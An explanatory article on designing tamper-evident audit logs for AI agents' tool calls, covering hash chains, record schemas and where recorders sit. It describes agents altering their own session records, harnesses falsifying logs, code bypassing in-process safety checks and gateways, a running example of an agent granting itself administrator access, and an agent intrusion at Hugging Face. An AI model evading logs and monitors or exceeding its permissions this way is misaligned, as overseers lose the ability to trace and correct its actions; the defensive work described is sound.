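# Tamper-evident audit logging of AI agents' tool calls

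## What an audit log of agent tool calls is for

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or changing the settings of a cloud account. The model itself produces only text, so it acts by outputting a tool call, a structured request to run a named function outside the model with stated parameters. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. An audit log of tool calls keeps an entry, called an audit record, for each request or for each decision to allow or refuse it, so that someone can later work out what the agent did and on whose authority. The log is tamper-evident if a checker can detect whether anyone has edited, removed or reordered its entries. Anyone with access to the disk can still destroy a tamper-evident log, but a checker can detect that this has happened.

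Tool calls that change permissions need such a record most. Cloud providers manage permissions through identity and access management (IAM). In IAM, a role is an identity that a program can take on while it works, and a policy is a document that lists permitted actions. Attaching a policy to a role gives those permissions to every program that uses the role.

Suppose an engineer asks a deployment agent to repair a release that fails because its role lacks permission to read one storage bucket. The agent could add that single permission, but it attaches the provider's ready-made administrator policy instead. The release goes through, and the role can now do almost anything in the account, including create new credentials. No attacker was involved, and the engineer, who sees a working release, may not look at the role again for months.

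### The path of a tool call

The engineer's request goes first to the harness, the software that runs the model. The harness adds the agent's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, then sends everything to the model, usually over the network to a model provider. The model's reply contains the tool call. In an example from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, one message contains an identifier, the tool name "get_weather" and the argument "Paris", and a second contains the same identifier and the result, "rainy, 57°F". For the deployment agent, the tool name would be something like "attach role policy", and the arguments would name the role and the policy.

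In a cautious set-up, the harness must send this call to the cloud through a gateway, a component outside the agent's control that can let the call pass, refuse it or hold it until a person approves. The cloud service then checks the credentials that came with the call, makes the change and returns a result, which the harness feeds back to the model for its next step. Someone could put a recorder, the component that writes the audit record, at any point on this route.

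| Where the recorder sits | What it can record | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| The user's chat window or ticket system | The request in the engineer's own words | Administrators of that system |
| The harness | What the model received and returned, and every tool call it passed on | Anyone with access to the host, and the agent itself if its tools reach the harness's files |
| The model provider | The text that came in and the reply that went out | The provider |
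| The gateway | The call as it arrived, and the decision on it | The gateway's administrators, often the operator's own staff |
| The cloud service | The change, and the identity that asked for it | The provider; for copies in the customer's storage, the customer's administrators |

A record at the cloud service would show that a role gained the administrator policy, but not that the engineer had asked only for a repaired release. The harness has the engineer's request, but it is also closest to the agent. A single tool call can also change the right-hand column by adding parties who could tamper with the record of that call. Once the deployment agent has attached the administrator policy, every program that uses the role may be able to change records in the same cloud account.

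### Debugging telemetry and audit logs

Most teams that run agents already record a lot for debugging. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span, a timed record of one operation, for each model call that produces a response or requests a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend fields such as the model's name and the number of tokens, but mark the chat history, which contains earlier tool calls and their arguments, as "Opt-In". That default is sensible for a team investigating a slow release, but for the deployment agent, the record of a model call could lack the name of the policy.

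An audit log has readers whose interests may conflict with the operator's, such as a customer's security team, an insurer or a court. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that common monitoring tools for agents assume that one party both produces and uses the telemetry, and that this party can change its own logs. That is fine when everyone involved wants to find the bug. But in one of the paper's scenarios, an agent from one organisation delegates a task to another organisation's agent, the result causes harm, and the two organisations end up in dispute. Each has its own logs and no reason to accept the other's.

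The deployment agent could be in that position. Its operator says that a manager approved the administrator policy, and the operator's database contains an approval. A customer who looks at the database cannot tell whether the approval was recorded that day or added the week after. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, argues in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that a vendor offering its own logs as proof is asking the customer for trust, whereas SOC 2, a common assurance standard for service companies, requires an independent auditor. Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a stake in the argument, but it seems right.

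### Who might alter the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues list four things an attacker might do to a log: edit an entry, delete it, change the order of entries, or show different histories to different readers. In the running example, the attacker could change "administrator" to "read-only", delete the entry, move a late approval before the call, or give the auditor one version and the customer another.

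The obvious person to tamper with the log is an outside intruder who has taken over the host and wants to hide what they did. Copying each entry to a second server as it appears already helps a lot against this intruder, unless the same stolen credentials give access to both machines.

The agent also belongs on the list, and it can do damage without hostile intent. It may delete log files while clearing disk space, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a document it was reading. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the ten agent setups tested in September 2026 could alter their own session records when they had full access.

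An insider, such as a log store administrator who also approved a bad change, has valid credentials and a legitimate reason to be on the machine, so intrusion alarms probably won't go off.

The operator, the company that runs the agent, also has a reason to alter the log if a truthful one would make it lose a lawsuit or a large customer. It owns the host, the log store and the second server, and usually holds the keys, so extra copies on its own machines don't prevent this. Only something outside its control can help, such as a fingerprint of the log that it deposited with another party before the dispute began.

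### Hashes, HMACs and signatures

Defences against all four rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same value, changing one character gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. Someone who noted a record's hash on Monday can therefore check on Friday that the record hasn't changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so if the hash is stored next to the record, an intruder can edit the record and replace the old hash with a new one.

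A keyed hash, or HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), is computed from the record and a secret key. An intruder without the key can still edit the record but cannot produce a matching HMAC for the edited version. Anyone who checks an HMAC needs the same key and could use it to forge one, so the method works between two machines that trust each other but proves little to an outsider.

A digital signature uses two keys instead of one. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures, and anyone may have the matching public key, which can only check them. This suits an outside reader much better, but an operator with the private key can still sign a rewritten record as easily as it signed the original. A valid signature also covers only the record's bytes, not its truth, so if the recorder wrote something false, the signature will still verify.

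### What a compromise leaves intact

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) works out how well these tools can protect a log on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. An untrusted machine keeps the log and only occasionally contacts a trusted one, as an electronic wallet might connect to a bank.

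At the start the two machines share a secret key, A_0. For each entry j the untrusted machine computes a hash Y_j that covers the entry and, through a chain, everything before it. It then protects that hash with the current key and replaces the key:

- Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), the keyed hash that goes into the log with the entry;
- A_(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A_j), after which the machine erases A_j for good.

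An intruder who arrives after entry t finds the key A_(t+1) and no earlier one. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the intruder cannot compute a valid Z for any past entry. Deleting entries is still possible, but making convincing replacements is not, and the trusted machine, which knows A_0 and can derive every later key, will find the gap at the next contact. (An intruder who gets in during the short interval before the machine replaces its key can still falsify the latest entry.)

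So a log can protect what the machine wrote before the compromise. Schneier and Kelsey offer no remedy for later entries, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. They also say that cryptography can reveal deletion if the machine ever reports back, but that preventing it takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or paper. They note that Clifford Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Years later, in a message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated the main caveat that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

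Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for agents. Schneier and Kelsey say their scheme is only of interest where there is no reliable, fast channel to the trusted machine, since otherwise the untrusted machine would simply send each entry there at once. A deployment agent that works through a cloud provider's interface is online whenever it acts, so its recorder can normally send entries immediately. This leaves fewer entries within an intruder's reach, though a captured recorder can still send false ones.

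The scheme works less well against the operator. The trusted machine can derive every key, so it could also forge every entry. If one company runs both machines, the evolving key protects the company from intruders but doesn't protect customers from forgery by the company.

In Schneier and Kelsey's argument, "compromise" refers to the machine that writes the log. A recorder in the gateway may still be sound when the deployment agent attaches the administrator policy, or even when a planted instruction has taken the agent over completely, and its entry about that call is then as reliable as any other. If the recorder runs inside the harness with the same access rights as the agent, losing control of the agent can mean losing control of the log in the same minute. The entries that investigators most want would then be written after the log could no longer be trusted.

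### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 investigators had to work with records from both sides of that line. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The agents were OpenAI's, running in an internal test of hacking ability; OpenAI later published its own technical report on the incident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

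Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline of 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is just under four and a half days, at an average of nearly three actions a minute. A responder reading one action a minute without sleep would need twelve days to get through them. Hugging Face had language models read the log instead and reports that this took hours, where such work usually takes days. Its first attempt failed because commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

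The count of 17,600 actions covers only the logs that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents may have performed many more. They had taken over a code sandbox at another company, with full administrator rights, and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that machine while shutting the attack down, according to the timeline summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That wording is more careful than the disclosure of 16 July, which referred to the "full attacker action log".

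Under Schneier and Kelsey's rule, the retrieved logs deserve little trust by themselves, because the agents controlled the machine that held them and could have written anything there. Hugging Face could use them as evidence because it could match them with records from its own interface and data-processing machines. The agents had also broken into some of those machines, so some of the platform's records were within their reach too. An action that appears in both sets is harder to dispute than one that appears only in the sandbox logs, which the agents could have edited.

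## Deciding what each record must contain

An investigator can match two records of one action, as Hugging Face did, only if both contain something in common, such as an exact time or a shared identifier. The log's designer has to choose these fields before anything goes wrong, because adding them to old entries later would be the kind of edit the log should expose. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that auditing an agent means linking what the user intended, how the work was delegated, what the agent had permission to do, and what it did. Ordinary system logs often contain only what the agent did.

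Bindschaedler and colleagues offer one template, with eight fields for each action. Two others come from drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone submit a draft. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format. It is one person's draft, it expires on 29 September 2026, and no working group has adopted it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, but it also lists the minimum that an audit log must contain. An IETF working group has since adopted that draft and replaced it with its own text, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS).

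### The questions an investigator will ask

Each record needs the name or a stable pseudonym of the engineer who made the request, and a reference to the original request. Without them, an entry can be traced only to the agent. The wording of the request matters almost as much as the name, because it helps show whether the agent exceeded its task. An agent might grant a role full access after being asked to "repair the release" or to "give the role full access", but it exceeded its task only in the first case.

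The record needs the agent's permanent identifier, software version and model. Sharif makes the identifier and version mandatory, so that an operator can connect a change in behaviour with an update, but leaves the model's name optional. That seems too lax, since a new model can change an agent's behaviour more than an update to the code around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues add hashes of the agent's program, the code that wraps each tool and any skill packages the agent loaded. A hash changes whenever the code does, even if nobody updates the version number.

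Each record should show what the agent was authorized to do, as well as which agent acted. Many services use OAuth, a standard where an authorization server issues a grant, a permission with a stated scope, and the agent presents a token as proof. The record should identify the grant, its scope, and the cloud role under which the call ran. It should not contain the token itself, because a thief who read the log could use it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash of the token instead.

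A tool's name is weak evidence without a version, because one version of "attach role policy" might accept only policies from a short list and the next might accept any policy. The exact parameters matter most, and Bindschaedler and colleagues record them twice, as the model proposed them and as the harness (the software around the model) sent them. The two can differ, for instance if the harness turns the short name "admin" into a full policy identifier. An investigator who has only the parameters the harness sent can't tell whether the model or the harness chose the administrator policy.

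The record must also contain the rule that allowed the call, the rule's version and the verdict. If a person approved the call, Bindschaedler and colleagues would record who approved it, when, and what prompt was on the screen. The prompt matters because a manager who clicked "Yes" under "Allow the agent to fix role permissions?" approved something different from a manager who saw the policy's name.

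A click may not be enough to show authorization. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorization server's complete log contains no matching grant, so the email broke the policy. Kasselman and colleagues likewise don't count a confirmation in the agent's interface as authorization until it is tied to a verifiable grant. The approval field should therefore refer to such a grant where one exists.

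An investigator learns very little about an IAM change from a return value of "success". Bindschaedler and colleagues also record the difference in state. For a role, that would be its list of policies before and after the call, which an engineer also needs to undo the change.

Sharif warns that an agent that controls its own clock can falsify timestamps, and suggests comparing them with the times that the tool's server reports. Timestamps also don't settle the order of calls that run in parallel. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore number events with a counter that only increases, and tag calls that the agent issued together so that a reader doesn't mistake one call for the cause of another.

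### Refused calls, failed calls and the need for two entries

The log should include refused calls as well as calls that changed something. Suppose the gateway refuses the administrator policy, and a minute later the agent creates a policy with the same permissions under a harmless name, which the gateway allows. The second call looks like routine work unless the log also contains the refusal. Refusals are also the operator's best evidence that the gateway works.

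The log should include failed calls because they can still change something. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, so the cloud service may still have attached the policy. Sharif allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated (passed to a person or a higher-ranking agent). CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on AI logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a refused or failed attempt.

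The recorder should also save one entry before the gateway forwards each call and another after the call executes. If the recorder crashes in between, or the call wipes the recorder's disk, an investigator with a copy of the first entry from elsewhere will at least know to check the role in the cloud account. The second entry contains the result, without which nobody could tell whether the role received the policy.

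Sharif rightly provides separate records for a call and its response, and links them by identifier. But every record must have an outcome, and none of the five values fits a call that is still running. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent checks a customer against sanctions lists. The call record has the time 14:00:00.150, the outcome "success" and a duration of 145 milliseconds, but nobody could know that duration before the response arrived at 14:00:00.295. A recorder that waited for the response before writing the call record would leave no trace of a call that crashed it. Adding a sixth value, "pending", would solve the problem.

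The same weakness affects the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, who combine the model's proposal and its effects in a single event. A recorder can complete that event only when the effects are known.

### Three schemas side by side

The AIMS column below follows the text of March 2026, before the working group took over the draft.

| Question | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Sharif | AIMS, from Kasselman and colleagues |
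|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The requesting agent, if there is one; no field for the user | No field for the user | The user or system that delegated the task |
| Which agent acted? | Hashes of the agent's code, tool wrappers and skills | Identifier and version; model optional | Authenticated identifier |
| Under what authority? | Scope of the delegation between agents | How strongly the agent's identity was verified; type of credential optional | The delegating user or system, and any risk state that influenced the decision |
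| Which tool? | Name, and hash of its wrapper | Name; server and version optional | Tool or resource; no version |
| Which parameters? | In full, as proposed and as sent | A hash only | None |
| Who or what allowed it? | Rule, verdict and policy version; approver, prompt and time | Policy reference and human override, both optional | The authorization decision |
| What happened? | Return value, change in state, or error | Outcome, and a hash of the response | Later remediation or revocation, and its cause |
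| When? | Timestamp and counter | Timestamp and link to the previous record | Timestamp and correlation identifier |

Only AIMS has a field for the person behind the request. It is also the only one to require a correlation identifier, a value that several systems include in their records of one action so that the records can be matched. However, only the schema from Bindschaedler and colleagues keeps the parameters readable, in a separate payload that the recorder can encrypt.

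Sharif goes furthest towards privacy by barring raw inputs and outputs from the log. An operator who wants to keep them must use a separate store, linked by the record's identifier. If that store is empty or lost, an investigator can test a guess against the hash but cannot recover the parameters from it. A hash can also look normal when the recorder has failed. In Sharif's example, the parameter hash of the sanctions check begins with e3b0c44298fc1c14, as does the SHA-256 hash of empty input. It is presumably a placeholder, but a faulty recorder that hashed an empty string instead of the parameters would log the same value.

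The lack of parameters in AIMS is more serious. Zhao examined the working group's September 2026 text and found that its seven minimum fields still include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. In the running example, a log that met the minimum could contain the same entry, "attach role policy, allowed", whether the policy lets the role read one bucket or do almost anything.

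Zhao also shows why better checking can't make up for this. Suppose the independent records show that a manager approved a policy change but not which policy. The manager could have approved the administrator policy, or only read access to the bucket. A checker who sees the same records in both cases has to reach the same verdict in both. "The manager approved this call" would be wrong in the second case, so a checker who must never be wrong can't say it in either.

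AIMS also does not specify the record's format. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion format to fill this gap, in which a signed record commits to the exact bytes of the request the agent sends after authorization. It too is an individual draft. Until the working group adds parameters to its list, an operator can comply fully with AIMS and still be unable to say which policy the agent attached.

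### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

Many teams will want to start from the OpenTelemetry data they already collect. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover tool calls. In its *LLM call examples*, the span for running a weather tool includes the call's identifier, the tool's name, the operation and the type "function", but not the argument, "Paris". The argument appears in the chat messages, which the conventions don't capture by default.

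A team that uses the standard instrumentation with its default settings will therefore probably log only which tools ran and how long they took. Opting in may not be enough either. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, cites a warning in OpenTelemetry's documentation that not every programming language yet supports the event that can hold these messages.

Switching everything on wouldn't fill every gap. TinyFish, a software company, points out that the conventions have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, which are enough to trace a failure to a particular build, but none for who authorized the agent or within what limits. OpenTelemetry still marks the conventions for model calls as "Development", so field names may change, and an audit log that borrows them should record which version it used. The conventions are worth borrowing because an investigator can then use a call's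 identifier to move from its audit record to its debugging trace.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models produce intermediate text, usually called reasoning, before they output a tool call. The call's parameters show that the deployment agent chose the administrator policy but not why it did. Its reasoning might contain a remark that two narrower policies had failed, or a sentence copied from a planted instruction. The operator would fix the first problem with a better tool and the second with better protection against hostile documents, so the reasoning could save an investigator days.

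Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning text out of the record. Reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, so it is an unstable basis for evidence. It also raises privacy and intellectual property questions, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Finally, the reasoning is an output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the call, a problem that matters more for an audit than for debugging.

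Their schema offers a partial substitute by recording which documents the agent had retrieved and which earlier tool results it drew on, with hashes of the retrieved content. If one of those documents contains the instruction "attach the administrator policy", an investigator can find it without reading the agent's reasoning. This won't help when the agent made a bad choice without such an instruction.

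Sharif compromises with an optional hash of the reasoning. The hash lets someone confirm later that a stored text is the original, but it is useless if nobody stored the text.

For most calls, it seems better to leave the agent's reasoning out. IAM calls are rare and consequential enough to justify an exception where the contract allows it. For these calls, the payload store should hold the reasoning text, and the audit record should hold its hash. Investigators should treat the text as a lead to check against other records, not as proof of why the agent acted.

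### Whether named fields help an investigator

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much their schema helps with searching. They planted a failure in a synthetic log, in which a poisoned document led an agent to take a destructive action. They then asked five questions: which document was poisoned, which calls followed, which rule evaluated the destructive action, whether one agent had delegated that action to another, and what the full chain of events was.

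In plain JSON logs, a text search for rule evaluations returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, giving a precision (the share of returned entries that are correct) of 0.013. A text search for delegations returned all 13 delegation events when only one was correct, a precision of 0.077. No text search could reconstruct the chain of events. Queries on named fields reached a precision of 1.0 on all five questions and missed no correct entries.

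The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. The same people wrote the incidents, the questions and the searches, and they acknowledge that plain JSON is a weaker baseline than a mature audit system. The text search also looked for "policy_eval" or "guardrail", which appear around every check, while the structured query used the exact rule name. A text search for that name, if the plain log contained it, might have done far better. In another planted incident, where an agent changed production systems by mistake, a search for "staging" returned two entries, one of them correct.

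The fields add little overhead. A structured event took 476 bytes, compared with 272 for plain JSON. The recorder wrote the structured event faster, in a median of 6 microseconds instead of 20, because the test also switched to a more compact encoding.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that, under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that repairs software releases probably falls outside both groups, unless it is part of a system that belongs to one of them.

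Article 12 leaves most design questions open. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection against tampering, so an ordinary editable log could satisfy its wording. Zhao adds that it doesn't determine which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A customer therefore can't tell from a vendor's advertisement of "Article 12 logging" whether the log would contain the name of the policy.

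Standards bodies are working out the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Zhao found that it was still at that stage in September.

Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is the draft with the broad definition of events, written by CEN, the European standards committee. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and Zhao found it listed as "under approval" on 29 September, when neither standard was final. The catalogue gives the European draft's publication date as 30 May 2027. If the EU later cites the standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

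CEN's draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that a system ran in the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, so the logs would need to include version fields.

### The full record of the running example

The two entries below combine the schemas for the deployment agent's call. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The recorder saves this entry before the call goes out:

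```json
{
  "record_id": "r-20418",
  "record_type": "call_requested",
  "sequence": 20418,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:32:07.412Z",
  "session_id": "s-7731",
  "call_id": "call-118",
  "correlation_id": "release-5521-118",
  "requested_by": {
    "user": "engineer-042",
    "request": "Repair failing release 5521",
    "request_source": "ticket-5521"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "deploy-agent-3",
    "version": "2.8.1",
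    "code_hash": "sha256:71c0...9e",
    "model": "example-model-2026-08"
  },
  "authority": {
    "grant_id": "g-9017",
    "scope": "repair releases",
    "cloud_role": "deploy-agent"
  },
  "tool": {
    "name": "attach_role_policy",
    "version": "1.4.0",
    "wrapper_hash": "sha256:b82d...04"
  },
  "parameters_proposed": {
    "role": "release-runner",
    "policy": "admin"
  },
  "parameters_to_send": {
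    "role": "release-runner",
    "policy": "AdministratorAccess"
  },
  "decision": {
    "verdict": "allow",
    "rule": "iam-changes-during-release",
    "policy_version": "12"
  },
  "approval": {
    "required": false,
    "approver": null,
    "prompt_shown": null,
    "time": null
  },
  "context": {
    "environment": "production",
    "sources": [
      {"name": "build-log-5521", "hash": "sha256:3fa6...c1"}
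    ],
    "caller_context_hash": "sha256:d94e...27"
  },
  "outcome": "pending",
  "previous_record_hash": "sha256:08bb...f3"
}
```

When the cloud service answers, the recorder adds the second entry:

```json
{
  "record_id": "r-20419",
  "record_type": "call_completed",
  "sequence": 20419,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:32:08.046Z",
  "session_id": "s-7731",
  "call_id": "call-118",
  "correlation_id": "release-5521-118",
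  "request_record": "r-20418",
  "outcome": "success",
  "error": null,
  "cloud_request_id": "req-6f19",
  "effect": {
    "policies_before": ["release-runner-basic"],
    "policies_after": ["release-runner-basic", "AdministratorAccess"]
  },
  "response_hash": "sha256:5ce7...ab",
  "previous_record_hash": "sha256:e210...6d"
}
```

The parameters are readable here because they contain no secrets. If a call set a password, the password would need to be redacted or encrypted. The caller context hash is a fingerprint of the context in which the agent made the call, including the agent's instructions. Listing the policies before and after the call requires two extra read requests to the cloud service, which is little overhead for a call that changes permissions.

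The entry deliberately includes the empty approval fields, because without them a reader couldn't tell a call that needed no approval from one whose approval the recorder had failed to save. In this version of the example, the gateway's rule allowed the change without anyone's approval. If a manager's approval later turns up in the operator's database, the operator will have to explain why the entry from 5 October has no approver.

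No single component on the call's path can fill in all these fields from what it sees.

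## Choosing who writes the record

An operator therefore has to combine records from several components and decide which of them an outsider could rely on. The main recorder has four realistic positions: inside the harness, in a separate proxy process on the same machine, in a gateway on another host, or in the service that carries out the action.

| Position | What it can record | What it misses | Who can switch it off | Added delay |
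|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The engineer's request, the model's proposal and the call as sent | Anything the harness drops or misreports | Anyone who can change the harness, including an agent with shell access | Microseconds |
| Separate proxy process | Every call and reply on its connection | Calls through a shell or the harness's built-in tools | The machine's administrators; the agent too, if both run under one user account | A local hop and a disk write |
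| Gateway on another host | Every call that arrives, the verdict, and the result if the gateway forwards the call | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrators | A network round trip |
| The service | The request as it arrived and the change it caused | The reason for the call, and calls refused earlier | The provider; the customer's administrators, where logging is optional | Usually none |

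A recorder inside the harness is the easiest to build and has the most context, but nothing protects it from other code in the same process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways around a safety check placed there. The agent's code can leave out the line that loads the check, replace the check with a function that does nothing, or change the verdict to "allowed" before other code reads it. These methods don't require a bug and would work equally well on a recorder.

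Son moves the check into the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, where the agent's code can't reach it. Son first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through this check. In the revised count of 59 paths, six reach protected resources without going through it.

Gateways on other hosts have the same weakness. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested one with two agent harnesses that kept their own shell, file and web tools. The model performed the sensitive action through those tools, and the gateway received nothing. An operator can disable the overlapping tools and block other network routes. It can also keep the cloud credentials at the gateway, so a call by any other route fails. This last measure seems strongest because it doesn't depend on finding every route.

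Kodathala's gateway can also record who made the request without relying on the harness. Users sign each message with their own key and send it through the gateway, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. This doesn't prove that the message led to the call, since a planted instruction could have triggered it while the engineer's session was open. By default, the gateway returns only a verdict and leaves the harness to run the call, so its log would show that the call was allowed, but not whether the role received the policy. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds of added delay for the decision, not counting the network trip to another host.

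The service's own record is the hardest for an agent to influence, and it covers calls by every route. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, draft revised September 2026) proposes that services record each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. For IAM calls, the gateway and the cloud service are the best pair of recorders. The harness log is still worth keeping for its context.

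### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

A hash chain, in which each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, protects the entries that the harness writes. If the harness is the only recorder, the chain can't reveal calls that the harness never records.

Suppose the agent makes calls a, b and c, but the recorder writes entries only for a and c. With H as the hash function and h_0 as an agreed starting value, the chain is:

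- h_1 = H(h_0, a)
- h_2 = H(h_1, c)

A checker who recomputes both hashes will find that they match, because the recorder never wrote b and so no hash depends on it. If the recorder had written b and an intruder had later deleted it, the hash stored with c would no longer match. A counter wouldn't reveal the missing call, because the recorder numbers its own entries, not the agent's calls. Signing the log or depositing its hash with an outsider would only confirm that a and c are unchanged.

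Zhao proves more generally that the log alone can't show that every call had approval, using the same argument as for missing approval details. A month in which every call had approval can leave exactly the same log as a month with one extra, unapproved call that the recorder left out.

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (did the recorded events happen?) from completeness (do the records include every event?). To test completeness, they start from outside documents, such as third-party confirmations, and look for matching entries in the books.

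At Zhao's invented firm, for example, the agent's signed log verifies and contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway recorded only the shared account, so an auditor can't tell which. A second recorder therefore needs to log which program made each request. For the deployment agent, that requires a cloud identity that no engineer uses.

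### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' own records with a separate log kept outside the harness. They gave one agent, aider, a hash chain over its own record, then modified it to falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but the separate log exposed every falsification.

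The outside log covered calls to the model and actions on the harness's surroundings, neither of which a harness can avoid. It contained every request to the model and every reply, as well as every process that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues compared it with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted by the harness, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

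The perfect score came from the easiest test, since the team knew what it had falsified. The false entries also concerned the model's text, not cloud actions. Two harder tests give a better idea of how the method would perform:

| Test | Planted changes found | Clean records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New records from a second vendor's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exceptions named in advance; 1 with all exceptions |
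| Records from a third vendor's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately adds. The team wrote some of them after reading the second vendor's records, so the figure of one false alarm is too optimistic. The third vendor's runs are better evidence, though they cover only three harnesses and coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes.

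The method also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection occurred in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with the third vendor's model. The rejected calls never ran, but a complete log would have included them.

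Careful reading didn't make up for the missing log. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

A second log can also miss tampering if it is in the wrong place. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failing test results to passes before the model received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results as the harness's record. Only the test program's exit code, a number indicating success or failure, exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A log of model traffic would not be enough for the deployment agent either, because the harness could falsify the cloud service's answer before passing it to the model.

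The operator could still rewrite the outside log, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the third vendor's runs. Every copy matched the log byte for byte. If a provider keeps these copies, a customer could ask for them in a dispute over what the model proposed.

Very few teams have such a second log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. This finding comes from language models' analysis of the source code. Models from two vendors produced the same result, but no person checked this part of the survey.

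### A proxy for MCP tools

A separate proxy is probably the quickest improvement for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. In MCP, programs called servers provide the tools. The harness often starts a server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a proxy into this connection. The harness starts the proxy, which starts the real server and passes messages in both directions. The proxy matches each reply to its request by identifier. It then writes a signed receipt with the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the output and two flags, "executed" and "ok". The proxy keeps the signing key and removes it from the environment variables that the server inherits.

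Maxwell distinguishes four outcomes. The last column applies them to the deployment agent.

| Outcome | What the proxy receives | executed | ok | Did the role gain the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | A normal result | true | true | Yes, if the server's report is correct |
| Failed in the tool | A result with an error flag | true | false | Possibly, because a tool can fail halfway |
| Rejected before execution | A standard error for an invalid request | false | false | No |
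| Crashed during the call | The connection closes without a result | true | false | Unknown |

Maxwell triggered each outcome ten times, and the proxy classified all 40 calls correctly.

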